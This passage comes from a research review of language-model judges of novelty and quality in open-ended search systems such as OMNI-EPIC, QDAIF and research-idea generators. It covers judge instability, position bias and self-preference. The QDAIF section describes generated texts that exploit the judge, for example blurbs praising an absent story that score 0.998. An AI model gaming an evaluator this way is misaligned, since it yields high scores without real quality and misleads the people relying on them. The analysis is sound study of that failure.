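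The comparisons also leave the cause of the extra variety unclear. The version without interest lacked both the second judge and the prompt's request for novel and creative tasks. Asking a model for novel tasks could produce more varied text without any filtering. Measuring the filter's effect would have required a version that kept the prompt and removed only the second judge, GPT-4o.

The version without an archive was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Claude ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model varies its answers least, so it was likely to repeat itself without earlier tasks to change the prompt. The result does show that the archive matters, but part of its benefit may come from varying the prompt.

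Each method also had only three long runs. If each run counts as one observation, an exact version of the test that Faldor and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even when every OMNI-EPIC run beats every run of the method it is compared with. The results suggest that OMNI-EPIC produces greater variety, but the statistical support is weaker than the word "significant" implies.

### Counting interesting tasks

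The second measure builds on one from *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes an earlier system that generated obstacle courses. Its starting point is that a system has stopped producing anything meaningfully new if its existing agents can already solve every new challenge. The measure, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

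1. When it first appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including those no longer in use.
2. The system eventually solves it.

Faldor and colleagues add a third condition, which requires a language model to judge the task interesting compared with those that agents have already solved. They call the resulting measure ANNECS-OMNI. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on it than both reduced versions, over five runs each.

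The third condition makes the measure partly circular. OMNI-EPIC had already selected for a language model's approval twice, in Claude's prompt and in GPT-4o's filter, and that approval then raised its score. The version without a judgment of interest had not selected for approval at all, so it could have scored lower even if people would have found its tasks just as interesting.

The third condition made no difference to OMNI-EPIC's own score, because every task that met the first two conditions also met the third. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that all the learned tasks were interesting. But the result would be the same if the judge approved almost everything such a system wrote, which is a serious possibility given the single rejection in the published run.

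The original ANNECS avoids this circularity, and OMNI-EPIC also scored significantly higher on it than both of the versions it was compared with, so its advantage did not come only from the judge's role in the measure. Requests for interesting tasks may have helped by steering Claude away from easy repeats, which would not count as challenging. But ANNECS shows only that a task was challenging and that an agent solved it, so a pointless task can still count. It also relies on the generated success checks to establish that the agent solved the task.

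### How long the novelty lasts

ANNECS-OMNI kept rising throughout the short runs. Faldor and colleagues conclude that the system kept creating new and interesting tasks "without stagnation" for as long as their budget allowed, which they call a new high point for open-ended algorithms.

The runs were too short to support much more than that. Those with training covered only about 25 tasks each. A cumulative count cannot fall, so stagnation would appear only as a flattening curve, which might not show within 25 tasks. The share of attempted tasks that agents learned did decline over the runs. Faldor and colleagues attribute this to rising difficulty, and they have some evidence, since agents that started from scratch fell further and further behind those that built on earlier skills. If the decline continued, however, the count would eventually flatten. The 200-task run was longer, but it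 trained no agents, so it could not show whether their learning would stall.

Another possible weakness would show up only in a long run. When GPT-4o rejects a task, the program discards it without reporting the rejection to Claude, so Claude could keep proposing similar tasks that also get rejected. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it unlikely because the retrieved examples keep changing.

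Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) later tested the same kind of filter for much longer in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, with a language model in place of the robot. One model, called the scientist, invents tasks and writes code or instructions for scoring them. Another, called the subject, attempts them. The scientist compares each proposed task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new".

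With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter (27%), including logic puzzles, code, legal questions and creative writing. The filter was stricter than in OMNI-EPIC's published run. Novelty, as GPT-4o judged it, declined slowly, and about 20% of new proposals were still passing by the end. Without the physics simulation, each task cost only about ten cents.

Human reviewers found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They largely agreed with the automatic scoring of the answers (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the scoring was slightly too generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks. The reviewers judged validity, difficulty and correctness, but not whether a task was interesting or new, so the 20% figure is based only on the model's judgments.

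Which tasks count as interesting depends on the model. When Lu and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the number of tasks judged interestingly new more than doubled, to 2,873. Claude's tasks were more abstract and combined fields in unusual ways. On an embedding map, they covered most of the areas that GPT-4o's tasks covered, plus some new ones. At least part of the increase therefore seems to come from Claude inventing a wider range of tasks. But each model judged its own proposals, so some of the increase could come from Claude being a more lenient judge. Running each model's filter on the other's proposals would help separate the two effects.

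### Choosing tasks by what they teach

Neither system shows that its tasks are useful outside its own collection. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether a specialist's skills transfer to other tasks. Some later work evaluates generated tasks by their effect on a learner.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested several ways of preparing generated tasks for training language-model agents. Filters that used a language model helped most, raising average benchmark scores by about 3 percentage points. One successful filter kept the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the most to reach an answer, which indicates difficulty more than interest. Having a model combine tasks, add constraints or make them harder worked no better than leaving them unchanged. OMNI-EPIC often makes new tasks in these ways, as it did with the rainbow bridge, although such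 changes may help a robot that learns one task at a time more than they help a language model.

Two members of the OMNI-EPIC team have since built a system with no judge of interest. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, set a fixed target, the game Craftax, and used a language model to write practice levels for it. The program chooses an existing level as the parent of a new one by its learnability:

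learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. A level can be a parent only if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time and still fails most attempts at any levels already derived from it. The language model receives the parent's description and the agent's results on the parent and on the real game. It then writes a new level, perhaps by removing tools that the parent supplied.

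Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds after 2 billion training steps. The table gives the average score for the full method, for versions with one part changed, and for the best method without generated levels.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smallest language model tested | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.82 |
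| Best method without generated levels | 41.59 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

The full method improved on the best alternative by 17%. Its agents defeated gnome warriors in 15% of attempts and gnome archers in 11%, while the methods without generated levels never defeated either. The benefit disappeared when the language model wrote levels without access to the parent or the agent's results, so its general knowledge of what makes a good level was not enough. Choosing parents at random lowered average performance by only about two points, but success against the gnomes fell below 1%, so the choice of parent mattered most for the hardest skills.

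Mitsides and colleagues did not test a judge of interest, so their results do not show that one would have been useless. Their exact score would also give the highest possible learnability to a level decided by a coin toss, because the success rate would stay at 50% even though the agent learned nothing. Measuring learning progress as well would detect that problem, but it would not detect a level that the agent can learn but that does not prepare it for further levels. Mitsides and colleagues leave open how to tell useful stepping stones from distractions, which is the judge's task in OMNI-EPIC.

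## QDAIF: a language model scores stories and poems for quality and variety

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC could use a program to test whether an agent had completed a task, though the test was sometimes wrong. No such test exists for whether a story is good. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) presents QDAIF, a system in which a language model judges both the quality and the variety of short texts. The rest of the system is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid.

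### From yes or no to a place in the grid

The main experiments produced opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. For each story, the judge had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was a high-quality story about both characters, with good flow, an interesting plot and no repeated sentences. A bare yes or no would leave most stories tied, so the program looks at how probable the model finds each answer. It works with the logarithms of the two probabilities, and the published scores fit this formula:

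score = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = log p(yes) − log p(no)

This is the same as p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)). If "yes" is nine times as likely as "no", the score is 0.9.

The judge measures variety the same way. It chooses between "horror" and "romance", or between "happy ending" and "tragedy", and the relative probability of the two answers gives a position between 0 and 1. The program divides this range into 20 bins, numbered 0 to 19. The bins are narrow near the ends and wide in the middle because most of the opinions fell into the two extremes when the bins were equal.

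One story from the published results shows how a candidate moves through the grid.

1. The program takes three stories from the grid and puts them in a prompt as examples. At the start of a run, the examples are three stories written by the researchers.
2. The generator, a model with 13 billion parameters, continues the prompt with a new story. A rich politician hires a spy to steal a valuable object, the politician's son recognises the spy, and the story ends with the spy's arrest and execution.
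3. The judge, a larger model, gives the story a quality score of 0.989, which makes "yes" about 90 times as likely as "no".
4. The judge puts the relative probability of "happy ending" below 0.005, so the story belongs in bin 0, the most tragic.
5. If bin 0 is empty, or if its occupant has a lower score, say 0.98, the new story moves in. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. A story that moves in can serve as an example in later prompts, and so become a parent.

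Two human readers gave this story 5 out of 5 and agreed that it was tragic. Bin 6 of the same grid held almost the same story with a charge of treason at the end, and in bin 9's version the spy escaped. The grid rewarded the stories for having different endings, even though they differed in little else.

### What the judge's scores showed

The researchers compared QDAIF with four simpler methods, running each for 2,000 iterations and repeating every run five times:

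- Fixed prompting used the same three hand-written examples every time.
- Shuffled prompting used the same examples in varying order.
- Random search added every new text to the pool of possible examples.
- Quality-only search kept the 100 texts with the highest quality scores as its pool.

They measured each run by its quality-diversity score, the sum of the best quality score in each bin. With 20 bins, the maximum is 20. QDAIF scored significantly higher than all four methods on opinions and stories. Random search kept poor texts and used them as examples, which produced more poor texts. Quality-only search produced less varied texts over time, and almost every opinion late in one run began with "I don't like".

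However, the same language model guided QDAIF's search and scored the results. The comparison therefore shows that QDAIF is good at collecting texts the model rates highly in every bin, but not whether people would rate them highly too.

A second experiment used GPT-4 to write and judge poems. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10 and matched it to one of five genres and one of five tones, which gave 25 cells and a maximum score of 250. QDAIF made new poems by prompting GPT-4 to rewrite stored ones in a different genre and tone. After 200 poems, QDAIF scored 130 on average, compared with 99 for rewriting the same starting poem every time and 76 for random poems.

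The random poems came from a prompt that asked for an award-winning poem without specifying a genre or tone. When each prompt named a randomly chosen genre and tone, simply requesting poems did about as well as a version of QDAIF given the same guidance. Much of the gap between 130 and 76 therefore seems to come from asking for different genres and tones, which does not require an archive.

GPT-4 also applied labels for poetic form loosely. It labeled a three-line poem a romantic sonnet and rated it 7, and labeled a poem of five verses a limerick and rated it 9. A program could have checked the number of lines. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never differed by more than a point, but that consistency doesn't make its labels accurate.

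A small programming test gives firmer evidence of variety, because the result did not depend on the judge's opinion. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to a sorting problem with each method. Direct requests produced bubble sort, a simple and slow algorithm, 95 times. QDAIF produced it 47 times and four other algorithms the rest of the time. Correctness hardly changed, with 77 of QDAIF's solutions and 78 of the directly requested ones passing the tests. In QDAIF, GPT-4 was again prompted for a different approach from the parent solution's, so that instruction may explain much of the gain in variety.

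### What human readers thought

The researchers also had six people, all co-authors or colleagues, read samples without knowing which method produced them. Each sample contained five texts from different parts of the grid, and two people read each text. They rated its quality from 1 to 5 and put it into one of three categories, such as horror, romance or neither. The human version of the quality-diversity score adds up the average quality in each category that the readers found. It equals 1 when all three categories contain only top-rated texts.

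| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average human score | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| Fixed prompting | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Shuffled prompting | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 3.500 |
| Quality-only search | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Random search | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 | 3.300 |

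QDAIF's clear lead in the judge's scores nearly vanished. It finished 0.005 ahead of fixed prompting, and readers rated its texts lower on average.

The overall scores were nearly tied, but the results differed widely between domains. QDAIF did better on both kinds of story and much worse on opinions. A likely reason is the wording of the quality question, which mentioned plot, flow and repetition for stories but only close relation to the topic for opinions. A dull or repetitive opinion could therefore score almost perfectly. But each domain's score is based on only five texts. Shuffling the same three examples changed the score for story genre from 0.650 to 0.861, which suggests that chance explains much of these differences.

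Two features of the study complicate the comparison with fixed prompting. First, for every method, the readers saw only the texts that the judge had scored highest in the chosen bins. Fixed prompting therefore also benefited from the judge, so the near-tie casts doubt mainly on the value of generating new texts from old ones. Second, filling the other bins was one of QDAIF's strengths, but a sample of five does little to reflect it.

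Readers also had no instruction to penalise copying. Texts from fixed prompting often reused phrases from the hand-written examples, and one opinion repeated an example word for word. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* warns that non-expert judges may favour memorised text. It therefore combines a quality score with the share of word sequences absent from the model's training data.

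The judge was better at categorizing texts than at rating their quality. It agreed with a reader's choice of category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed 95% of the time.

### Texts that exploited the judge

Readers' ratings generally rose with the judge's quality score, but the relationship disappeared among texts scored between 0.995 and 1. At 0.995, the judge assigns "yes" 199 times the probability of "no", and at 0.999, 999 times. QDAIF replaces the lower-scoring text with the higher-scoring one, although readers saw no corresponding gain. The researchers suspect that the search found phrasings that raised the score without improving the text.

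The clearest examples come from runs that started without hand-written stories. One text reads like a blurb for a story about a politician and a spook, and says "It has a lot of suspense and is well written." Asked whether the text contained a high-quality story, the judge gave it 0.998, but both readers gave it 1 out of 5. Three of the other four texts in that sample also praised a story instead of telling one, and got the same rating from readers. Among the opinions, texts that repeated part of the generator's prompt scored above 0.99.

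Hand-written examples reduced the problem but did not remove it. The highest-scoring opinion in the main QDAIF sample, at 0.999, states three times that the writer would rather eat vegetables than meat at a restaurant, and readers rated it 2.5.

Such failures were hard to detect from the judge's totals. The judge's quality-diversity scores were comparable for runs with and without hand-written examples, but the average human score was 0.772 with the examples and 0.383 without. When the researchers tried larger generators on story genre, readers' average rating rose from 3.43 for the smallest to 4.03 for the largest, but the judge's total did not rise.

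Even so, the judge worked better than a simple formula. The researchers also tried scoring opinions by how close their embeddings were to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search produced near-copies of the phrase, and the human score was 0.308, about half of QDAIF's 0.617. To make the judge harder to exploit, they suggest training it further on human feedback, or using several different models in the hope that they make different mistakes.

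### Choosing what should vary

QDAIF varies stories only along the axes its users choose. The researchers tried several other axes for the spy stories, with one run for each. On the axis from "hero spy" to "hero politician", QDAIF filled every bin and scored 19.6 out of 20, the highest total of the five axes in this test. But many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected or omitted the other character. One story in the most politician-centred bin has no spy at all, yet the judge gave it 0.81 on a question that required both characters. The researchers point out that anyone writing about a spy and a politician would care how the two interact. This axis led to stories with less of that interaction, which the total score did not reflect.

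Other axes failed in different ways. Stories at the "historical" end often had no recognisable historical setting. On an axis from poetic to formal, many of the poetic bins stayed empty. The low total score of 12.7 made this failure visible, unlike the failure on the hero axis, which looked like a success.

The same generator and judge can also look better or worse depending on the width of the bins. Compared with equal bins, uneven bins raised the total for opinions but lowered it for story genre. The researchers still found the stories from the uneven bins more striking, with stronger horror and romance.

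The researchers propose asking a language model which kinds of variety people would care about, much as OMNI asks which tasks are interesting. As a first step, they ran QDAIF with one axis of variety and added a second halfway through. The results came close to those of a search that used both axes from the start. This shows that a search can take on a new axis while it is running, but it doesn't test whether a model would choose good axes, because the researchers chose both.

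### Comparisons with expert writers

More recent work has tested newer judges against better-qualified readers. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers examine fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by language models. The writers made 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original.

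The study first tested a formula for novelty that gives high scores to word sequences that are rare in a model's training data. Rarer sequences were more likely to be creative, but writers considered only about 9% of the rarest quarter of expressions creative. This is partly because creative expressions are uncommon anywhere, and the writers found only 7% of all expressions original. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average rarity. The formula also gives high scores to rare expressions that don't fit their context, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Rarer expressions were less likely to fit in text from two open models, but not in human writing.

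Saakyan and colleagues then asked language models to find the expressions that writers had marked. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that writers had also marked with the share of the writers' expressions that the model found. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for original expressions, compared with about 10 for random choices. That is a respectable result, since a perfect score would require predicting each writer's taste. For expressions that did not fit their context, GPT-5 scored 13.5, compared with 2.3 for random choices, and no model reached 20. A judge that is weak at spotting bad fits may let a search keep fresh wording that does not work.

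GPT-5's novelty scores also helped predict which of two passages expert writers would prefer. Their odds ratio was 1.88, where 1 would mean no relationship. This was slightly higher than the 1.66 for the Creativity Index, a measure based on rare word sequences, but adding GPT-5's scores to the index did not improve the predictions by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5's count of expressions that did not fit helped predict the preferences of users on a public comparison site, but not those of the experts.

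*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less favourable results. It compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise. This study and the one on picking out original phrases can both be right, because a model may recognise an unusual expression and still be unable to tell whether a whole story would surprise a reader.

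*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt could alter a model's judgments of creativity, and that models favoured particular labels. Both faults would matter in QDAIF because it uses the probabilities of single words such as "yes" and "horror" to decide which texts to keep. The paper also found that the Creativity Index mainly measures variety of vocabulary, so it is not a safe replacement for a language-model judge.

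## Research ideas: how stable model judgments of novelty are

Unlike deciding whether one likes a short story, judging whether a research idea is new requires knowing what other researchers have already done. Systems that generate research ideas nevertheless rely on language models for this judgment, both to discard weak ideas during a search and to report how novel the remaining ones are.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports an early large comparison of research ideas from a language model and human experts. The team had 49 researchers each write a project proposal and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the generated ideas 5.64 for novelty and the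 human ones 4.84. The human writers had only ten days and, on average, ranked their proposals at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the study did not compare the model's ideas with their best work. Nobody had yet carried out any of the proposals, and the team planned a further study to see whether the ratings would hold up.

The generator also repeated itself. It wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 (5%) remained after a program removed those whose embeddings closely matched an earlier idea. Language models also could not reliably pick out the ideas that reviewers had rated highly. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often, 56.1% of the time, when Si and colleagues split them into two groups. The same model had picked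 the accepted paper from pairs of accepted and rejected conference papers 71.4% of the time. The two tests differ, but the gap suggests that a judge that works on finished papers may not work on ideas.

Later judges have the same problem. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that models' rankings of research proposals match a human panel's rankings less closely than individual reviewers' rankings do. The gap was larger for novelty and feasibility than for clarity.

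### Labels taken from peer reviews

A judge's disagreement with reviewers is hard to interpret if the reviewers often disagree with each other. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested judges on ideas whose reviewers did not disagree about novelty. The ideas came from submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

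1. Claude Opus 4.6 copied out every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed that a paper's contribution was new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.
2. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. It also had to be an accepted paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area.
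3. A paper counted as less novel if most of its reviewers disputed its originality and none praised it. It also had to be a rejected paper from the bottom tenth of its area.
4. Opus 4.6 removed experimental results from the abstracts, so that judges would see only the ideas.

This produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, which form the human-only set. A mixed set keeps the 154 novel ideas but replaces the less novel ones with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet wrote each idea as an abstract in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area and no access to papers.

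The judges were three Claude models and three GPT models, all with training data that ends before the submission deadline. In pointwise judging, each model is given one idea and classifies it three times as novel enough for a leading conference or not, and the majority answer counts. In pairwise judging, each model is given two ideas from the same area and picks the more novel one, three times in each order. An even split counts as a tie.

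The table gives the scores for the standard set-up. The pointwise score is the average F1 for the labels "novel" and "not novel". The pairwise score is the percentage of correct choices, with half credit for ties. Guessing would score about 50 on either measure.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, human-only | 60.7 | 70.7 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
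| Pointwise, mixed | 69.1 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| Pairwise, human-only | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Pairwise, mixed | 57.1 | 72.1 | 88.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 | 80.5 |

These scores are modest for such an easy test. Each human-only pair matches one of the most admired papers in an area with one of the most criticised, while ideas competing for a place in an archive are usually much closer in quality. Pairwise comparison worked well on human papers, but five of the six judges did worse when one idea in each pair came from a model.

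### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

Reviewers never saw the generated ideas, so the mixed set relies on the assumption that each one is less novel than the human idea it is paired with. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which reviewers rated generated ideas as more novel, but the two studies compared different kinds of ideas. Si and colleagues selected the best of thousands of ideas from a model that was given related papers, and compared them with proposals that people had written in a few days. Sternlicht and colleagues compared a model's first attempt with some of the highest-rated papers at a major conference.

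They also tested the assumption on the pairs where it was most likely to fail. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. Opus 4.6 had failed to choose the human idea in 25 of these pairs, including all 21 of its failures on the mixed set. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the generated ideas novel. One generated idea was a network that learns how events in sound, images and text cause one another. The professor called it a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques.

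This is good evidence that Opus 4.6's failures were real mistakes rather than labeling errors. But it is still one person's opinion, and some of the pairs that Opus 4.6 got "right" could be mislabeled. The results on instability do not depend on the labels, because if a judge picks different ideas from the same pair under two prompts, one of its choices must be wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

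### Small changes to the question

The standard prompt defines novelty and warns the judge not to credit haphazard combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues tried five other reasonable prompts and changed other parts of the set-up one at a time. The table gives the pairwise scores on the mixed set.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
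|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 72.1 | 88.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 | 80.5 |
| No warnings about trivial novelty | 44.5 | 58.8 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
| No definition of novelty | 52.3 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Which idea did reviewers judge novel? | 66.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| Which idea is novel? | 44.5 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 60.1 | 78.2 | 45.8 |
| Which idea did reviewers judge more novel? | 44.2 | 71.8 | 86.7 | 54.9 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
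| Five related abstracts supplied | 67.9 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 64.6 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| Low reasoning effort | not available | 71.8 | 88.3 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Ideas rewritten as short plans | 51.9 | 65.9 | 83.1 | 64.9 | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| Two calls instead of six | 56.8 | 71.1 | 87.0 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 78.9 |

The most striking change came from rewording one sentence of the prompt. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The other version didn't mention reviewers and asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 scored 94.8 with the first version and 45.8 with the second, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs, although the ideas were identical. Most of the changed verdicts switched to the generated idea, which GPT-5.4 chose in about 4% of pairs when the prompt mentioned reviewers and in about 49% when it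 didn't.

Opus 4.6 reacted differently to the same change. On human-only pairs, its correct choices fell from about 79% to 58%, but its wrong choices also fell slightly, from 10% to 7%, while ties rose from 11% to 36%. A search could handle this kind of failure more easily, since a tie at least indicates that the judgment is uncertain.

The sentence about reviewers may help by hinting that the judge should look for the idea that resembles a real paper, since a generated idea has never been through peer review. Consistent with this, leaving out the sentence lowered every judge's score more on the mixed set (by 6 to 49 points) than on the human-only set (by 1 to 11 points), where both ideas had been through review. Rewriting every idea as a plan with two fields, purpose and mechanism, did not remove the effect. This is evidence against the judges relying on writing style, but they could still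 rely on vague content, which would survive the rewriting. The hint cannot be the whole explanation, however. The prompt that asked which idea reviewers had judged *more* novel also mentioned reviewers, yet every judge scored lower with it on the mixed set than with the standard prompt.

No wording was safest for all judges, either. In pointwise judging of human papers, removing the warnings about trivial novelty raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 7. A prompt tuned on one model therefore may not suit another.

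Some of this instability averages out when a judge compares two idea generators over many pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model under four prompts. For the three GPT judges, the stronger model's share of wins changed by at most about 7 percentage points, even though changing the prompt altered 13% to 25% of their individual verdicts. When Sonnet 4.5 judged its own ideas against those of Opus 4.5, Opus's share of wins ranged from 38% to 67%, although ties, which did not count as wins, may explain some of that range. An open-ended search benefits less from averaging, because each verdict determines whether a particular idea stays in the archive and can become a parent.

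### Repetition and order

A judge may also give different answers to the same prompt, though this seems to matter less than changes in wording. Using one answer instead of the majority of three changed pointwise scores by less than 5 points, and sometimes raised them. But verdicts that change in opposite directions can leave the score the same, so these results show only that repetition adds little accuracy.

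In pairwise judging on the mixed set, Opus 4.5 tied on 18% of pairs with six calls per pair and on 33% with two calls, one in each order. GPT-5.2 tied on 3% with six calls and 12% with two. A judge that always chose the idea in a particular position would tie equally often with two calls or six, so the judges' answers must also have varied from call to call.

Order has an effect of its own, which a little probability can separate from random variation. Suppose a judge ignores order and picks a given candidate with probability q on every call. The chance that it picks different candidates on two calls is

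2q(1 − q),

which is never more than one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, so random variation of this kind cannot be the full explanation. Their judges were older open-weight models comparing answers to general questions, and they chose the first answer 78% of the time. For Gemma 2, swapping the order changed the winner in 78.8% of pairs.

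The same reasoning can be applied to the ties on research ideas. If order made no difference, six calls would split evenly with probability

20q³(1 − q)³,

which is at most 31%. Without a definition of novelty in the prompt, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 58% of the mixed pairs, so order must often have decided its answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 never tied on more than 10% of pairs in any set-up with six calls, which suggests that order effects are much weaker in some newer models.

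Asking the judge to compare two candidates in both orders and averaging its answers removes the advantage of position. But Awuni and colleagues point out that whenever the judge's choice changes with the order, the pair becomes a tie, which also hides any real preference the judge had. The search then needs another rule for deciding which candidate to keep.

### Do judges favour their own output?

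A model that judges its own ideas may favour them. This bias is difficult to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that controlling for the quality of the answers is not enough to isolate self-preference. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and may vote for its own wrong answer for that reason. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge still favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured again.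 They count only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' wrong answers slightly more. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods would have called self-preference. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. Asking judges to reason before voting reduced it in some cases and increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

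A judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni and colleagues tested this in four model families, with no judge rating its own output. They compared the support a family's answers received from its own judge with the support the same answers received from the other judges, so differences in answer quality cancelled out. All four families received extra support from their own judge, averaging 6.7 percentage points. Controlling for length, style and blind human ratings hardly changed the result. Familiarity seems to play a large part, since each judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

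*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge, using medical questions. Physicians have not finished their blinded review, so the paper measures differences between judges but does not show which are right.

A judge from another company would solve the problem only if it had different preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data on models choosing between texts, found that the models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. The research-idea pairs are inconclusive because Sonnet 4.5 declared far more ties than GPT-5.1. Sonnet chose its own idea over the human one in 25% of the mixed pairs, and GPT-5.1 chose Sonnet's idea in 30%.

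### Where experts and judges part ways

Whatever its cause, a model judge's preference for generated ideas is a problem for a search if experts do not share it. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this with research questions instead of full ideas. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to reconstruct the questions behind 746 published papers. Six models then read the earlier work each question was based on and proposed five questions of their own.

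Two experts compared 50 of the original questions with GPT-5.5's alternatives, without knowing which was which. One expert chose the original as the less obvious question in 78% of cases, and the other in 56%. As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in 52% and the original in only 18%. Gemini had worded the original questions, so a preference for its own wording would have favored the originals. Part of the gap between experts and judges may come from using the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, because a judge's errors probably helped the question it scored highest. The experts reached the same verdict as each other in 60% of cases, and agreed with the judges in only 22% to 40%.

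The comparison format also affected the judgments here. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the original in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

The experts said that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. An embedding could not detect this, and placed the original questions closer to those papers than the generated ones. A more specific prompt did better. When Sinhahajari and colleagues prompted Gemini to rate from 0 to 3 how closely each question was tied to a single source, the originals averaged 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini could therefore detect a fault that it missed when prompted about novelty in general. But someone first had to notice the fault and put it into the prompt, much as earlier researchers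 added rules to their novelty formulas.

### Reading the judge's internal state

Another remedy uses what a model computes before it answers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from 2022 and 2023 ICLR papers, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on reviewers' ratings. The models they tested gave reasons much like the reviewers' but often reached different scores.

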